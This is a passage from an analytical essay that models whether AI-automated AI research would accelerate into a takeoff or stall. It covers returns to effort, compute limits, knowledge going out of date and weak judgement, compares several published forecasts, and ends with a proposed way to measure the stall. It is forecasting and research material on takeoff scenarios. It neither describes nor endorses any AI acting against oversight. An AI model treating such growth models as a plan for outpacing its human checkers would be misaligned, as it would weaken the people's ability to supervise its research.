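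The versions differ because leading models grew along with companies' computing budgets. A company with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many small experiments, but if its main model is also ten times as large, it can run only as many full-scale experiments as before. It therefore matters how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Their results do not always hold for larger models, as Anthropic found with weak-to-strong supervision.

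The data also cover only four companies over eleven years, and neither version includes a company whose labour suddenly grew a hundredfold while its chips stayed the same. Even a precise estimate from past budgets would have to be extrapolated to that case, which is the one that matters for a takeoff.

Better algorithms can partly relieve the shortage. If a new method trains an equally capable model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level of capability. This helps less if researchers must always experiment on the newest and largest models.

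Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added evidence on both sides in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If so, outsiders who rely on those estimates would underestimate how many full-scale experiments Anthropic's chips can support.

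But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because a company can use a modest amount of computation for the final training run and a lot for the experiments that made it efficient. The first statement weakens the claim that progress needs ever larger training runs, but it does not show that algorithms would keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, which the simple model assumes.

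### Where the old explanations would fit

The explanations for AM and Eurisko change different parts of this model, and they do not all lead to a plateau.

Representation exhaustion would appear as a falling r, because each doubling of effort would bring fewer doublings of capability. With r at 1.2, if the first doubling of capability took a year, the fifth would take seven and a half months. If r then fell to 0.7, each doubling would take longer than the one before. A new representation could raise r for a while, much as Eurisko's heuristics improved after Lenat split them into short slots.

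Heuristic decay needs an extra term. The simple model treats past research as a permanent stock, but some of what researchers know about one generation of models stops being useful for the next. If a fraction δ of the stock goes out of date each year, the second equation becomes

dE/dt = cS − δE

When r is below 1, this turns slowing growth into a plateau. If r is 0.7, c is 1, and a fifth of the stock goes out of date each year, capability levels off at about 43 times its starting value, because all new research then goes into replacing what goes out of date.

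When r is above 1, the same term creates a threshold. Growth accelerates above that threshold, but below it knowledge goes out of date faster than the system can replace it. This is close to the choice Yudkowsky called "bottleneck or breakthrough". A system that stalls on its own could therefore accelerate later if people pushed it past the threshold, so an early stall would not prove that the limit is permanent.

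The evaluator limit would reduce the share of research output that is useful. A constant loss would delay progress but not stop it from accelerating. If half of all accepted results are worthless, each doubling of capability takes twice as long, but with r = 1.2 each is still shorter than the last. Acceleration could stop if judgement gets worse as the work gets harder. At r = 1.2, losing a further 11 per cent of useful output with each doubling is enough to cancel the acceleration, and losing more makes growth slow down.

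If closure failed, the two equations would no longer be linked. The system would produce better software, but the better software would not help it do research, so dE/dt would stay constant. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which is a real but weak link of this kind.

If the system could get missing knowledge only from people or slow experiments, the lack of it would act more like a shortage of chips. Hidden help from people would contradict the starting assumption that AI supplies all the effort.

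Yudkowsky argued against expecting progress to stall just as AI takes over research. Human engineers have kept improving chips at a steady pace, and it would be a strange coincidence if the problem became much harder just as AIs began working on it. This is a good argument against a sudden fall in r caused by the subject itself. It is weaker for evaluation, because handing research to AI also removes the people who were checking it, so it would be no coincidence if judgement got worse at the same moment.

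### What current models include

In the Forethought model, Davidson and Houlden assume that returns (r) fall as software approaches its physical or mathematical limits, so growth eventually slows even if it accelerates at first. But this gradual decline towards a distant limit differs from representation exhaustion, which can set in early. Their forecast also begins after AI can fully automate AI research, so they assume the evaluator problem is already solved, at least to the standard of human researchers.

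The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats judgement as a separate input to research progress, alongside coding labour and computing power for experiments. This input, "research taste", is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and better taste gets more progress from the same chips. The model comes closest to including the evaluator limit, but it assumes that taste keeps improving as AI systems become more capable. An AI system whose judgement improved on scored problems but stayed poor on open ones would not fit that assumption well.

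| Possible cause of a stall | Forethought | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Falling returns | Yes, as software nears its limits | Yes |
| Limited computing power | Hardware held fixed | Yes, as a separate input |
| Poor judgement | Assumed solved at the start | Yes, as research taste |
| A new representation that raises returns | No separate term | No separate term |
| Research knowledge going out of date | No separate term | No separate term |

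An r estimated from past data already reflects the new representations researchers invented and the knowledge they lost during that period, so leaving out a separate term for either is not always a mistake. The omission matters if AI systems would invent fewer representations than people did, or if faster progress would make old knowledge obsolete sooner.

### How far the forecasts disagree

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of 2025, is a story about a company that has superhuman AI coders by early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project forecast a later date for the automation of coding, partly because it treated the early speed-up from AI assistance as smaller.

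Davidson and Houlden instead forecast what happens once AI can do all AI research. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that this automation would compress more than three years of progress into one, but only about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten, even though their central estimate of r was above 1.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people for dates instead of building a growth model. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when they expect AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests.

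Part of this apparent two-decade gap comes from comparing different milestones. AI could automate most AI research years before it matched top professionals in every office job. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before AI solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics that autumn. Readers can't infer a forecaster's reasons from a date alone. Someone who says 2050 may expect a low r, a shortage of chips, or slow progress on the last few occupations.

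In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A small effect is plausible, because the delay affected only one company and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. If the group thought progress depended closely on each large training run, its estimate should have been much nearer to six weeks.

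### Can two or three old programs support a forecast?

The early programs are a very small and unusual sample. Only AM's decline was measured, Eurisko's project ended for other reasons, and people remember both programs because they were impressive. Both also had almost no knowledge by current standards. A forecaster could reasonably decide that they provide no evidence about systems trained on much of what people have written.

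A long record of failure can also be weak evidence about whether a takeoff will eventually happen. Yudkowsky applied Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n attempts without a takeoff, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1 in n + 2. After three failed programs, the fourth would have a 20 per cent chance. After a hundred failures, the next attempt would have a chance of about 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the next hundred succeeds would still be about 50 per cent.

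The rule also assumes the attempts are alike, and people disagree about what AI should be compared with. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist, extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer chips. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry, each of which greatly sped up economic growth. An online commenter compared it with past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky thought such comparisons work well for projects that closely resemble earlier ones, but that when everyone picks a different comparison, the new case is probably too different for any of them.

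The best reply to the objection is that even a single program, such as AM or Eurisko, can reveal a way for self-improvement to fail, and researchers can then look for the same failure in modern systems. They have found one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose gains tapered off when the improver was kept fixed. That result would be worth including in a forecast even without the evidence from AM.

The same approach could test the evaluator limit. An AI company could record which improvements its systems accept and have independent researchers retest a random sample for each new generation of models. If the share that passes falls by more than about 11 per cent with each doubling of capability, progress would no longer accelerate at an r of 1.2.
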